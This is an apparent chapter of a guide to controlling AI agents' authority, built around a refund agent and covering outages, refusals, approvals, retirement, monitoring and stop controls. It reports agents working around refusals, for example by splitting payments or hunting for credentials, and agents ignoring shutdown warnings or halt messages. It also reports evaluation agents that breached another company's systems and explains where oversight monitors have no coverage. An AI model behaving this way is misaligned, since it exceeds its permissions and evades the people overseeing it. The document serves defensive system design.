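Estimating p is hardest for very harmful actions. By the rule of thumb for trials without failures, a company would need about 6,000 past cases without a bad one to be reasonably confident that the rate of bad cases is below 0.05%. Few companies have that record for a new agent. The refusal rule also uses average losses, so it treats a certain loss of $500 as equal to a one-in-2,000 chance of losing $1,000,000. A business that couldn't survive the larger loss should refuse sooner than the refusal rule suggests.

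### When an attacker causes the outage

Applying the rule requires knowing the share of actions that are bad during an outage, but records usually show the share on ordinary days. The two can differ greatly if an attacker can cause the outage. Web browsers are the best-known example.

A website's certificate ties its name to a cryptographic key. If somebody steals the key, the authority that issued the certificate can revoke it. Browsers used to check each certificate with that authority through a protocol called OCSP, and accepted the certificate if no answer came. This is failing open, which browser developers call "soft-fail". ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post by the Chrome engineer Adam Langley, gives the reasons. A hotel's Wi-Fi login page may need a certificate while the hotel's network blocks the connection to the authority, and the authority's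 servers may be down. Refusing the certificate in those cases would have cut people off from legitimate websites.

But to use a stolen key, an attacker has to intercept the victim's connection to the site, and anyone who can do that can usually block the OCSP query too. Langley compared the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash" because it worked nearly all the time but failed when someone needed it.

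Some people in the industry still wanted the checks back. In 2017, Kirk Hall argued on the mailing list of the CA/Browser Forum, which sets the rules for web certificates, that even if 10% of queries went unanswered, the other 90% would greatly improve security. Markham (2017), of Mozilla, replied in *Certificate lifetimes* with Langley's comparison. Hall's 90% applies when nobody is interfering with the network, but an attacker could block every answer.

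The shop could make the same mistake. Suppose 2% of refund claims are normally false. That is below the 5% threshold, so the shop decides to pay during outages. In a ten-minute outage, the agents would usually receive about ten claims. An attacker overloads the decision service and submits fifty false claims, which brings the agents up to their limit of six a minute. About 84% of the payments in that outage then go to false claims. Even if only one outage in ten is an attack, about 35% of all payments during outages go to false claims, because the attacker submits so many.

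A check that fails open can still help if the attacker can't control the failure. *No, don't enable revocation checking* (Langley, ImperialViolet, 2014) gives the example of signed programs that arrive by e-mail. Someone who can send a victim a malicious program often can't block the victim's connection to the certificate authority, so a check that is skipped when the network fails will still catch many of these attacks.

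Strict refusal lets the same attacker cause an outage instead. Langley warned that if every browser required an answer, taking down one OCSP service would also take down many websites. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) describes a design for controlling agents and acknowledges that it has this weakness. The agents must periodically renew their standing with a central authority, so an attacker who jams the network or misdirects their requests can halt every agent in the affected area for as long as the attack lasts. The paper recommends several routes to the authority and a second site for it.

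The shop should refuse refunds when it can't reach the decision service, because an attacker who blocks the service can then do much less damage. Blocking it for a busy hour would delay about sixty refunds, at a cost of $300. If the shop pays unchecked, the attacker can collect up to $36,000 in the same hour, because nothing can read the running total that would have stopped the payments at $2,000. A rival who only wants to annoy the shop's customers would still gain something from the refusals, which is a reason to keep the decision service on a private network that outsiders can't flood.

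### How browsers stopped depending on a live answer

Both attacks work only if the check has to contact a distant service at the critical moment. Browser makers reduced that dependence by sending revocations to the browser in advance. Chrome, for example, began receiving a list of important revocations through its update system. An attacker can still block the updates, but has to keep blocking them from the moment of revocation until the attack, instead of for a few seconds during it.

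Chrome's selective list contains about 35,000 of four million revocations, or roughly 1%, according to Mozilla's *CRLite*. Mozilla's own system, also called CRLite, compresses all of them into about 300 kilobytes of downloads a day. Firefox updates its copy every twelve hours and checks each certificate on the user's machine. As Firefox moved to local checks, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* also sets the goal of refusing certificates of unknown status wherever possible, which is much easier when the revocation data is already on the machine.

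In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) also reduced the maximum life of certificates from 398 days to 47. Twenty-five certificate issuers and all four browser makers voted for it, five issuers abstained and no one opposed it. The limit falls to 200 days in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029 (*SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era*, 2025). The ballot calls validity periods "incredibly reliable" and describes the services that report revocations as unreliable. A certificate, like a lease, expires on schedule even if someone cuts the connection.

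Since January 2026, Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate issuer, has gone further by offering certificates that last 160 hours to anyone who asks for them (*6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). When it announced the plan, Let's Encrypt (2025) said these certificates would contain no address for checking revocation, so their short life takes the place of the check.

Availability was only part of the reason for these changes. Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service in August 2025, after a peak of about 340 billion requests a month. Its main reason was privacy, because each query revealed to the issuer which site somebody was visiting (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*). Six days would be far too long for the refund agent's credential, but the same method applies. A payment check is harder to disrupt if the enforcement point already has most of what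 it needs and the permission expires without anyone having to send a message.

### Between refusing and allowing

The shop doesn't have to choose between stopping everything and paying blind. Five arrangements let some work continue during an outage:

| Arrangement | What continues | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Grace period | payments under a recently confirmed permission | a withdrawn permission works until the period ends |
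| Read-only mode | looking up orders and drafting decisions | the agent reads data it should no longer see |
| Holding actions | taking in claims for later payment | a backlog, and requests that go out of date |
| Redundant decision services | everything | all copies share the same fault, or one has old records |
| Emergency access | a few actions that a person considers urgent | misuse that comes to light only afterwards |

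A grace period is how long the system still honours an earlier permission when it can't reach the decision service. EHV effectively has one, because its agents can keep working until their current period of validity ends. OpenAI's engines do something similar when they reuse stored permissions. For the shop, a two-minute grace period would cover many short faults. But an attacker could cut the connection just before the manager withdraws the grant and use those two minutes to obtain twelve more refunds, worth up to $1,200. The grace period has to run from the decision service's last confirmation, because if every payment restarted it, it would never end for a busy agent.

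The shop can make a grace period safer by capping the money as well as the time. It could reserve $200 of each shift's budget at the enforcement point, only for refunds of up to $20 during outages. The enforcement point can track this spending without the main database. The shop then loses at most $200 per shift, however long the outage lasts and whoever caused it.

In read-only mode, the agent can still look up orders and prepare decisions, so payments go out quickly once the service is back. Read access still needs a limit. If the manager withdrew the grant because the agent was copying customers' addresses into its e-mails, read-only mode would let it keep collecting them. The shop could restrict the mode to orders with an open complaint and block outgoing messages.

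Deferring an action works well for refunds, because a refund worth paying now is usually still worth paying a few hours later. *Faramesh* (2026), a system that places a checkpoint between agents and their tools, lets its operator choose whether to deny or defer actions when the connection to the checkpoint fails. A deferred action needs an expiry time as well as a fresh check before it runs. For example, an order to buy at this morning's price may be a bad idea by the afternoon.

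Redundancy reduces outages without loosening any rule. If two copies of a decision service each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, both are down for one millionth of the time, or about 2.6 seconds a month. Shared faults increase that downtime. If both copies always fail together, the second adds nothing, and the shop is back to 43 minutes a month. Google had a copy of Service Control in every region, but all of them read the same faulty policy within seconds.

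So new rules should reach one copy first and the others later. Revocations need to arrive sooner, so the shop could send them through a faster channel that can only remove permissions. A faulty message on that channel could stop legitimate payments but couldn't allow false ones. The enforcement point should query the second copy only when the first doesn't respond. If it also did so after every "deny", a second copy that had missed the latest revocation could allow a payment that the first had correctly denied.

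Redundancy can also cover the agents themselves. In an experiment with several cooperating agents, *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) replaced any missing or invalid agent output with that of an ordinary program, which passed on only the piece of information assigned to that agent. This raised the share of components available from 73% to 100%, and no forbidden information leaked in any of the 80 runs of each version. But even with the substitutes, only 35% of the permitted runs delivered what they should have when a language model assembled the pieces, compared with all 40 when ordinary software did. A similar program in the shop could fill in a refund request from the order record while a helper's model was down, as long as the request went through the usual checks.

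Emergency access lets a named person act without the normal check, provided somebody reviews the action afterwards. It has to work when other systems have failed. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own security products, so a network-wide outage could lock its engineers out of the tools they need to fix it. The company had emergency routes, but they gave only a handful of people access to a few tools. It has since built backup authorisation for 18 important services and practised using it with more than 200 staff in April 2026.

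For the shop, emergency access might let the manager pay one stranded customer directly through the provider's website. The manager, not the agent, should hold this access, because an agent that could declare its own emergency could get around every refusal. A low limit, an expiry time and an immediate message to a colleague would make misuse less likely. The later review may lead to better rules, but it doesn't recover money already paid out.

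### When stopping is dangerous

The decision rule assumes that waiting does less harm than a bad action. If waiting does more harm, D / H exceeds 100% and refusing is never the better choice. For example, suppose an agent monitors hospital patients and can call a nurse. A false alarm wastes a few minutes, but a patient may die if the agent fails to call when needed, so it should be able to raise the alarm even if no permission service is available.

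EHV's rule makes no exception for cases where halting does harm. An agent that has been out of contact for too long enters a "Safe Halt State", which blocks all outgoing actions. The paper cites medical monitoring and energy grid control as cases where EHV puts safety ahead of availability. But a patient monitor that can't alert anyone isn't safe, and a power grid needs adjustments whether or not its controller has permission to make them.

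*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots that take instructions from a language model, separates mission actions from emergency actions. The robot refuses to continue its mission after an invalid signature, outdated information or an error in the checking software. It may still stop moving, release a dangerous force, return to a marked safe position or ask a person for help. These few emergency actions were authorised in advance and have their own policy, which sets narrow conditions on the robot's state.

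The choice of emergency action matters because stopping isn't always the safest option. A robot arm that freezes while pressing on somebody's hand continues to press. The conditions that trigger emergency mode should depend on the robot's own sensors as far as possible, since the network may be what failed. An attacker who triggered the mode could still interrupt the robot's work, but could only choose among actions that its designers considered safe.

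Refund agents need a similar but shorter list. Cancelling a queued refund, alerting the manager and recording what happened should work while the decision service is down. Compensating payments should wait until the service returns.

### Starting again

Resuming paused operations can cause an outage, as happened at OpenAI on 4 March 2026. A protective mechanism had paused some of the operations that assign computing capacity to the company's models. OpenAI (2026) explains on its status page that other automated systems kept queuing changes during the pause, based on outdated information. When the pause ended, all the changes ran at once and took many of the engines that run the models out of service. Users had about half an hour of errors and delays before engineers reassigned the capacity by hand. OpenAI said it would prevent queued actions from running in large batches after a long pause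 and improve its detection of outdated information.

Google had a related problem in June 2025. When Service Control restarted in one of Google's largest regions, so many of its processes read from the same database at once that they overloaded it. Full recovery there took up to two hours and forty minutes, although the faulty check was off after forty minutes. Google had not built in randomised exponential backoff, a standard remedy in which each program waits about twice as long after every failed attempt, with some random variation to keep thousands of programs from retrying at the same moment.

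Suppose the shop's decision service is down for thirty minutes while one claim a minute comes in. Thirty refunds are waiting when it returns. If the agents pay six a minute while new claims keep arriving at the same rate, they clear the backlog in six minutes and pay 36 refunds. At an average of $60 each, that comes to $2,160, more than the $2,000 budget for a whole shift. The system should stop at $2,000 and ask the manager about the rest. Raising the limit automatically to clear the queue would remove that check just when a hidden batch of false claims is most likely.

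Before any payment goes out, the enforcement point should report what it spent during the outage so that the running total is correct. The fresh check on each waiting refund also has to catch duplicates. Some customers will have written again after hearing nothing, so their claims may be in the queue twice. The manager may already have paid others through emergency access. If the shift ended during the outage, the old grant has expired, and its refunds have to wait until someone approves them under the new one.

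## How agents behave when permission is refused or withdrawn

Suppose the enforcement point refuses a $140 refund because the manager hasn't approved it. No money leaves the shop, but the agent is still running and the complaint is still open. The agent could now do any of five things:

| Response | For the $140 refund |
|---|---|
| Stop | leave the complaint open and do nothing more |
| Report | tell the manager that the refund failed, and why |
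| Retry | send the same request again |
| Use an authorised alternative | ask the manager to approve the payment |
| Look for another route | send two refunds of $70 |

Splitting the refund is the dangerous response. Each half is below the $100 limit, so both would go through if the enforcement point didn't add up the payments for each order.

### Why an agent may look for another route

Developers train agents largely by rewarding them for finishing tasks, which often requires getting past errors. If a file is missing, for example, a capable agent looks for another copy. A refusal reaches the agent in much the same form as an error, so the agent may try to get past that too. If the reward depends only on the final result, an agent that bypasses a refusal gets the same reward as one that finishes with permission, and more than one that stops. Claw Times quotes OpenAI on the resulting pressure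 to treat an approval boundary as "just another obstacle to overcome".

An agent can try to get around a refusal while trying to help. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that began searching for other credentials without asking after its login failed partway through a task. Anthropic calls such behaviour overeager, because the agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve.

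Philosophers call a more general version of this argument instrumental convergence. Many goals are easier to reach if an agent keeps running, so agents with very different goals would tend to resist being switched off. Access to tools is useful in the same way. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have several goals at once, including respect for people's preferences. Staying on may serve one goal and conflict with another, so we can't predict what the agent will do from the argument alone, without further assumptions about how it weighs its goals.

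Thorstad summarises 2025 experiments in which the three most capable of thirteen models kept working after a shutdown warning in 88–95% of runs. A Google DeepMind team later eliminated this behaviour in three leading models by making the instructions clearer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks often kept trying after being blocked, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user.

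DeepMind's result suggests that unclear priorities explain much of the shutdown behaviour, which is encouraging because a company can rewrite its instructions. But the company can't test every wording in every situation, and OpenAI's experience is a reason to repeat the tests whenever a new model replaces an old one.

### Telling the agent in time

An agent can also lose permission without being refused, while it is preparing an action. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 tasks in which this happened, with two different ways of losing permission per task. The instructions allowed the agent to make a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. After the agent's first preparation or write, the program withdrew the approval or altered a fact on which it depended. The agent then had no signal, a notice delivered with the result of its preparation, or a status tool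 it could consult at any time.

The service in these runs didn't check permission itself, so the agents' own choices determined the outcome. The table counts the runs in which an agent completed its task through an unauthorised change:

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which it used the status tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
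| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |

Fable has fewer runs because Anthropic's safety filter declined some of the requests.

When the notice arrived in time, GPT, Fable and Sonnet went ahead in only one of 95 runs. Gemma also improved, but still went ahead after more than a quarter of the notices. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures, it sent the write together with the preparation, before a notice could arrive. The shop should therefore make the agent wait for the result of its preparation before requesting a payment.

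Without a signal, the agents often could not know that permission had been withdrawn. But in 14 of the 36 cases, an ordinary read would have shown the change. Gemma still went ahead in 13 of those 14, Qwen in 11, Sonnet in nine and GPT in eight. Fable answered 11 of them and went ahead in six. A status tool helped only the model that used it regularly, so the shop should tell the agent when permission is withdrawn and not expect it to ask.

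The tasks were synthetic and run once per condition, and few everyday instructions state the rule so plainly. An agent can also avoid unauthorised actions by being too cautious. In a separate test, where models could only commit or abort, GPT went ahead with four of 215 requests marked invalid but also aborted all 54 valid ones.

### When the instructions name an alternative

Santos-Grueiro also had the models fix two old bugs in Requests, a widely used Python library, and publish the result. Publishing to "production" would release the code to users, while "staging" was a separate place to try it out, and each had its own permission. The instructions named a command for checking permission and told the agent to publish to staging if it lost approval for production.

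GPT, Fable and Sonnet each did four runs in which the approval for production disappeared without notice. All 12 unauthorised releases went through when the service checked only that nobody else had changed the code, and none did when it also checked permission. After the refusal, the agents published to staging in 11 of the 12 runs and stopped in the other. No agent had checked its permission before the first attempt. When the withdrawal was visible, the agents published to staging in all 12 runs.

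The code passed its tests even in the unauthorised releases, so a manager who looked only at test results would have noticed nothing wrong. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, so their reaction to a refusal is unknown. The other three models mostly took an alternative given in their instructions, which doesn't show whether they would have found a permitted one by themselves.

In the service tasks where the service enforced permission, 42 of each model's 108 runs with a change left a legitimate way to finish, such as renewing an outdated fact. GPT found it in 30 runs, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in nine. The other 66 runs left no legitimate way to finish, so the correct response was to stop.

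More informative refusals can improve such figures. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) made a protective step fail, such as the scan required before an upload. A gate then blocked any action that lacked its protection. One version of the gate returned a generic refusal, and the other also listed what was missing and how to fix it. The agents had the same tools in both cases, and neither version let an unprotected action through.

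With the fuller message, GPT-4o mini completed 21 of 33 tasks safely, up from 9 of 35. DeepSeek Flash completed all 35 safely, up from 28 of 36. The gain for GPT-4o mini is less certain because its confidence interval reaches zero. DeepSeek V4 Pro had little room to improve, and Qwen Plus improved only slightly.

### What a refusal should contain

A good refusal gives the reason, the steps that remain permitted and whether a retry could help. The refund agent might get these:

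| Situation | Reason | What the agent may do | Retry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $140 refund without approval | above the $100 limit | ask the manager | only once she approves |
| grant withdrawn at 14:00 | no permission to pay refunds | hand the open cases to the manager | no |
| decision service timed out | no decision yet | leave the refund in the queue | the enforcement point repeats the check |

The last row needs its own wording because a timeout isn't a judgement on the request. *When Guardian Approval Goes Wrong* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex used to show the same message for timeouts and refusals, so operators looked for faults in their rules when the problem was a slow network. OpenAI gave them separate messages in April 2026.

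When Codex's automatic reviewer denies an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent may continue only with a "materially safer alternative" and must otherwise stop and ask the user. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, the reviewer examined 720 actions and denied seven. The agent found a safer path after four denials and asked the user after the other three.

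Offering an agent more permission after a denial is riskier than explaining the denial. *AC4A* (2026), a system for controlling agents' access, has four settings for handling a denial. Under the first three, the agent can ask the user, work around the missing resource, or have a language model draft the permission for the user to approve. Under the fourth, the system applies the drafted permission without the user's approval, and the agent retries until it succeeds. A refusal then does little more than delay the action, and an attacker could manipulate the model that writes the permissions, according to the paper.

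### Limiting repeated attempts

Repeated failures can make an agent more likely to drop a required protection. Ma and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, running without a gate, did so in 7 of 36 runs when the protective step could fail once, 16 when it could fail twice and 20 when it could fail three times. Qwen Plus showed no such rise.

Anthropic stops its coding agent, Claude Code, after three denials in a row or 20 in a session and passes the case to a person. If nobody is there to ask, the program ends. *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex stops after three denials in a row within a turn, or ten among its last 50 reviews. A limit on consecutive denials alone would not stop an agent that takes a harmless action between forbidden ones.

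In long sessions, wrongful denials can add up and count against a fixed total. Anthropic's automatic checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000. At that rate, an agent that did nothing wrong would receive 20 denials in about 5,000 actions. Counting only denials among recent actions avoids this buildup.

The shop should count attempts by what they would achieve, not by their exact wording. Three refused payments on order 7731 could come from three different agents and be for different amounts. If the enforcement point counts them together, it can freeze payments on that order and alert the manager. Because the freeze covers only that order, a customer who provoked the refusals would block only their own refund.

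Agents sometimes try to get round a rule through a series of steps that each look acceptable. After such incidents, OpenAI paused its long-running model and added a monitor that reviews the whole session. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who may resume it if the alarm was false. Anthropic's checker, which judges single actions in light of the conversation, missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, usually because it mistook something the user had said for consent. Because monitors make such mistakes, they can add to the shop's fixed limits but shouldn't replace them.

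### A request to stop is not a stop

Agents may notice an instruction to stop but continue the task anyway. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, sent a halt message to two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, in the middle of a server check. The models never mentioned the message in 20 runs when it was part of a command's output. When it arrived in the conversation, they acknowledged it in all 20 runs but still finished the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs even when the message was in the output.

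Newer models may not need such prominent notices, since three of the five Santos-Grueiro tested heeded nearly all the notices that came with a tool's result. But Ma and colleagues found 68 runs in which agents continued with unprotected actions even after receiving a genuine, signed report that the protection was missing.

Munirathinam then had the program around the agent end the run as soon as a halt message appeared. This stopped all 120 runs across six models, whereas the same models stopped by themselves in 28 of 120. This result follows from the design, because the models never got another turn after the message. The method covers only agents running inside that program.

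### Whether an explanation helps a misbehaving agent

An informative refusal can also help an agent get around the rules. If the message includes a $100 payment limit, the agent may split a $140 payment into two payments of $70.

Leaving the agent's own limits out of refusal messages protects very little. The agent needs to know the $100 limit to do its job properly. It could also work out a hidden limit from bare refusals, since about ten yes-or-no answers can find a threshold between $1 and $1,000 to the nearest dollar. The split payments succeed because nothing totals the refunds on an order, and the shop has to fix that whatever the message contains.

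Refusals should reveal less about rules for detecting fraud than about other rules. If a shop holds every refund for a customer with more than three claims in a month, and the refusal explains this, an agent under an attacker's influence could keep each false customer at three claims. The agent should learn only that a person will review the case, and the full reason should go into a log that the manager can read but the agent can't. The refusal also shouldn't include other customers' details or the names of accounts that the agent has no permission to see.

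The models in Ma and colleagues' experiments had ordinary tasks to finish and no instructions to defeat the gate, so the gains from fuller messages apply to agents that will take a permitted route. For those agents, the benefit is large enough to justify explaining most refusals. The experiments don't show how much an explanation would help a hostile agent. Against hostile agents, the shop has to rely on the enforcement point and on keeping the provider's key out of their reach.

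## Who grants, reviews and withdraws authority

Controls on an agent's authority depend on the people who grant, review and withdraw it. An enforcement point allows a $140 refund once the support manager approves it, whether she read the complaint or clicked "approve" without looking. It also accepts a grant she signed last year for a trial that everybody has forgotten.

### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve a long run of harmless requests tend to stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue. Coding agents are prone to cause it because many ask before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's 2026 article on Claude Code's auto mode reported that users approved 93% of these prompts.

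That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. If 93% of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would have approved 93% too. A better measure is the share of bad requests that the reviewer rejects. The shop could estimate it by occasionally sending the manager a fake request that she should reject, such as a refund for an order that nobody placed. Airports test their X-ray staff similarly, with images of weapons. If she rejects 12 of 20 fakes, she probably stops about 60% of the bad requests that are equally easy to spot.

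The number of requests also matters. Suppose one claim arrives every minute and a proper review takes 30 seconds. If every refund needed approval, the manager would spend two hours of each four-hour shift on reviews. If only claims over $100 needed her approval, and one in ten exceeded that amount, she would spend twelve minutes.

Developers of coding agents have reduced the number of permission prompts partly by using sandboxes, closed environments that limit which files and network addresses a program can reach. An agent can work freely inside the sandbox and has to ask only when it needs something outside. Anthropic said in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut prompts by 84% in its own use. Sandboxes suit programming because most of the work can stay inside them. They help less with tasks such as issuing refunds, which have to change something outside the sandbox.

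The other way is to let a model review the actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a quick filter checks each action, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the filter flags. The filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage reduced that to 0.4%. But the second stage also clears some actions that the filter was right to flag. Together they missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. They also missed 17% of real overeager actions, but that sample had only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Without a catch rate for people reviewing the same actions, it's hard to know whether the model catches more than the users it replaces would.

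### Grants that nobody remembers

Many forgotten grants begin as pilots. Suppose the shop first tries the refund agent for two weeks, and the manager sets no end date because the trial will be over soon. The agent does well, so it stays. A year later the manager leaves and the IT department closes her account, but the provider's key isn't tied to that account and still works. By then two other programs use the same key, so nobody dares to cancel it.

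A lease for each shift doesn't solve this if software renews it automatically. The grant behind the lease needs its own end date, perhaps after 90 days, and a person who has to justify extending it. If nobody responds to several reminders, the grant should lapse. That may interrupt useful work, but it alerts somebody that the owner is missing.

eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* recommends named owners for agents, along with limited permissions and credentials that companies can revoke quickly. The owner answers alarms, reviews the grant and eventually retires the agent. Because owners also leave, the shop should link the agent's record to its staff records, so that a departure either transfers the agent to somebody else or suspends it.

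Each agent also needs its own identity. If the refund agent logs in as the manager, cancelling its access locks her out too, and nobody can tell from the payment records which of them paid. If three agents share a key, the shop can't cut off one without stopping the other two. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket recommends one key per agent so that when a key runs in a loop and triggers charges, the company can tell which agent is responsible.

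METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, assessed the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, these agents often have permissions comparable to those of employees, and METR knew of no company with strict requirements for human oversight of their actions.

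### Retiring an agent

Retirement is becoming a routine job. IT Brew cites a KPMG survey from the second quarter of 2026 in which 53% of large US companies had adopted agents. Drawing on the practitioners that IT Brew interviewed, the shop could retire its refund agent in these steps:

1. **Find out what it does.** Guy Bourgault of the services company Concentrix recommends examining the agent's last 60 days of activity. That would miss a job that runs at the end of each quarter, so the shop should also look through a year of scheduled tasks.
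2. **Map what depends on it.** The shop lists the people, systems and other agents that rely on the refund agent, warns them and arranges a replacement.
3. **Withdraw its access.** The manager ends the grant, and somebody cancels the agent's key on the provider's own site and revokes its OAuth tokens. Will Pocknell of Insight, an IT company, adds settings that make one system trust another. For example, Google Cloud may accept a token from Microsoft's identity service, Entra, until somebody removes the setting.
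4. **Settle unfinished work.** The shop checks queued refunds, pending payments and the helpers' cases, and tells outside companies that the agent no longer acts for it.
5. **Deactivate and archive it.** Bourgault advises keeping the prompts, guardrails and reference material so that the company can bring the agent back quickly.
6. **Test the result.** Somebody tries each old credential and confirms that the service refuses it.

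Pocknell describes a more thorough clean-up that leaves almost no trace of the agent. That conflicts with Bourgault's archive, and it could destroy evidence the shop would need if somebody later discovers a false refund. The shop can delete the agent's working copies of customers' data but keep the payment and approval records. If it brings the agent back, the agent should get a new grant and new keys, because the old ones reflect decisions that nobody has reviewed since.

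### Noticing in time

A stop control does nothing until somebody knows there is something to stop. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 took this course, according to OpenAI's technical report and the press coverage:

- **11–13 July:** Agents in an OpenAI cyber security evaluation break into Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the attack.
- **20 July:** OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them.
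- **21 July:** OpenAI makes this public.

OpenAI traced the attack a week after it ended. Without an earlier alarm, neither Control Room's 35-second stop nor an instant one would have prevented any of it. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so there was plenty of evidence for a monitor to find.

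Monitoring can detect problems only in the activity it covers. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, each sent a researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to examine its internal monitoring. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports that METR looked at internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models and estimated that about 75–94% of their traffic was eligible for monitoring.

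OpenAI had reported a much smaller gap, saying that less than 0.1% of traffic from its internal coding agents lay outside its monitoring, according to IT Brief UK. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI's covers coding agents and METR's covers all agent traffic from the stronger models. METR's estimate also describes the system as it stood up to 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Outsiders can't check the estimate in detail, because OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact.

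"Eligible" also means only that the monitor could have examined the traffic. If a monitor covers 75% of an agent's actions and recognises 80% of the bad ones it examines, it catches 60% of all bad actions, assuming bad actions are equally common among those it doesn't cover. An agent that wanted to avoid notice would prefer to act badly where the monitor has no coverage.

Wider coverage also means more false alarms. At the 0.4% rate of Anthropic's checker, agents that take 10,000 harmless actions a day produce 40 false alarms, and the people who investigate them can tire just as approvers do. The shop can reduce their workload by automatically stopping payments on clear signals, such as twenty refunds in four minutes, and sending people only the doubtful cases.

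### Who may press stop

The person who can stop the refund agents doesn't need the right to grant them authority. The shop can therefore let several people stop the agents, including whoever is on call at night, without giving any of them control over money. Restarting the agents is riskier because it restores their authority, so it should require both the manager and one colleague.

Staff also need to know how sure they must be of fraud before they stop the agent. Suppose an unnecessary one-hour stop delays sixty refunds, at a cost of $5 each, and failing to stop a real fraud costs the full $2,000 budget. Stopping is cheaper on average if the chance of fraud exceeds 300 / (300 + 2,000), or about 13%. Staff who fear blame for a false alarm will probably wait for much stronger evidence, so the shop should tell them in advance that a wrong stop is acceptable.

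That changes when other people depend on the agent. Computer Weekly quotes a critic of proposed US legislation, Marlin, who points out that nobody has defined who decides, how fast, or what happens if a false alarm takes down something critical. Marlin also warns that criminals could steal a stop button, fake an order to use it or hold it for ransom. For the shop, these precautions would help:

| Misuse | Precaution |
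|---|---|
| somebody steals the means to stop | it can only stop, and its use alerts the manager at once |
| somebody fakes an order to stop | the system accepts only signed orders from listed people |
| somebody blocks the restart and demands money | two people hold a separate route for restarting |
| a false alarm stops too much | the operator can stop one agent or one grant, not only everything |

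While the agents are stopped, the manager can still pay an urgent refund through her emergency access.

More than one company may be able to stop the same agent. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should shut down AI built into business software. It makes sense for each to stop what it controls. The customer can withdraw the authority it granted without affecting anyone else. A vendor that turns off a model to stop one harmful agent may also stop thousands of harmless ones.

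A platform can also refuse an agent access to a user's account. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) compares three arrangements for deciding whether the agent gets access. If the platform decides, it can protect its systems, but it can also block useful agents that threaten its business, which discourages people from investing in them. If the user decides, the agent's maker bears only part of the harm that the agent does to others and so spends too little on safety. Under the third arrangement, the platform must admit agents that meet certain requirements, including explicit authorisation, revocability and audit records, and may exclude the rest.

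Zhang and Xu favour certification, which loses the least value in their simulations. They chose the figures for those simulations and don't present them as estimates of real disputes. In their model, the best rule depends on the setting, and the case for platform control is stronger where privacy and infrastructure security matter most. A payment provider seems close to that kind of setting.

### Stop products

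Several companies began selling stop controls in late 2026. The AI Kill Switch from the security company CrowdStrike lets a security team end an agent's process where it runs, prevent it from restarting and cut off its access to the company network, according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. Nvidia's Sentry, launched on 28 September, monitors agents at the hardware level and quarantines those that leave their boundaries, IT Brew reports.

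Blocking a restart keeps a stopped agent from running again, and cutting network access helps against a tool that keeps running after its agent has stopped. But neither would stop a refund already in the shop's queue or an outsider with a copied provider key, so the shop would still need to use a fence, withdraw the grant and cancel the key.

Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the security company Mitiga, told Cybernews that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop and proving afterwards what it did. A product that controls only one organisation's agents also can't stop an attacker's agents elsewhere. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today" and advised companies to control their own agents and defend against everyone else's.

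### Laws and official guidance

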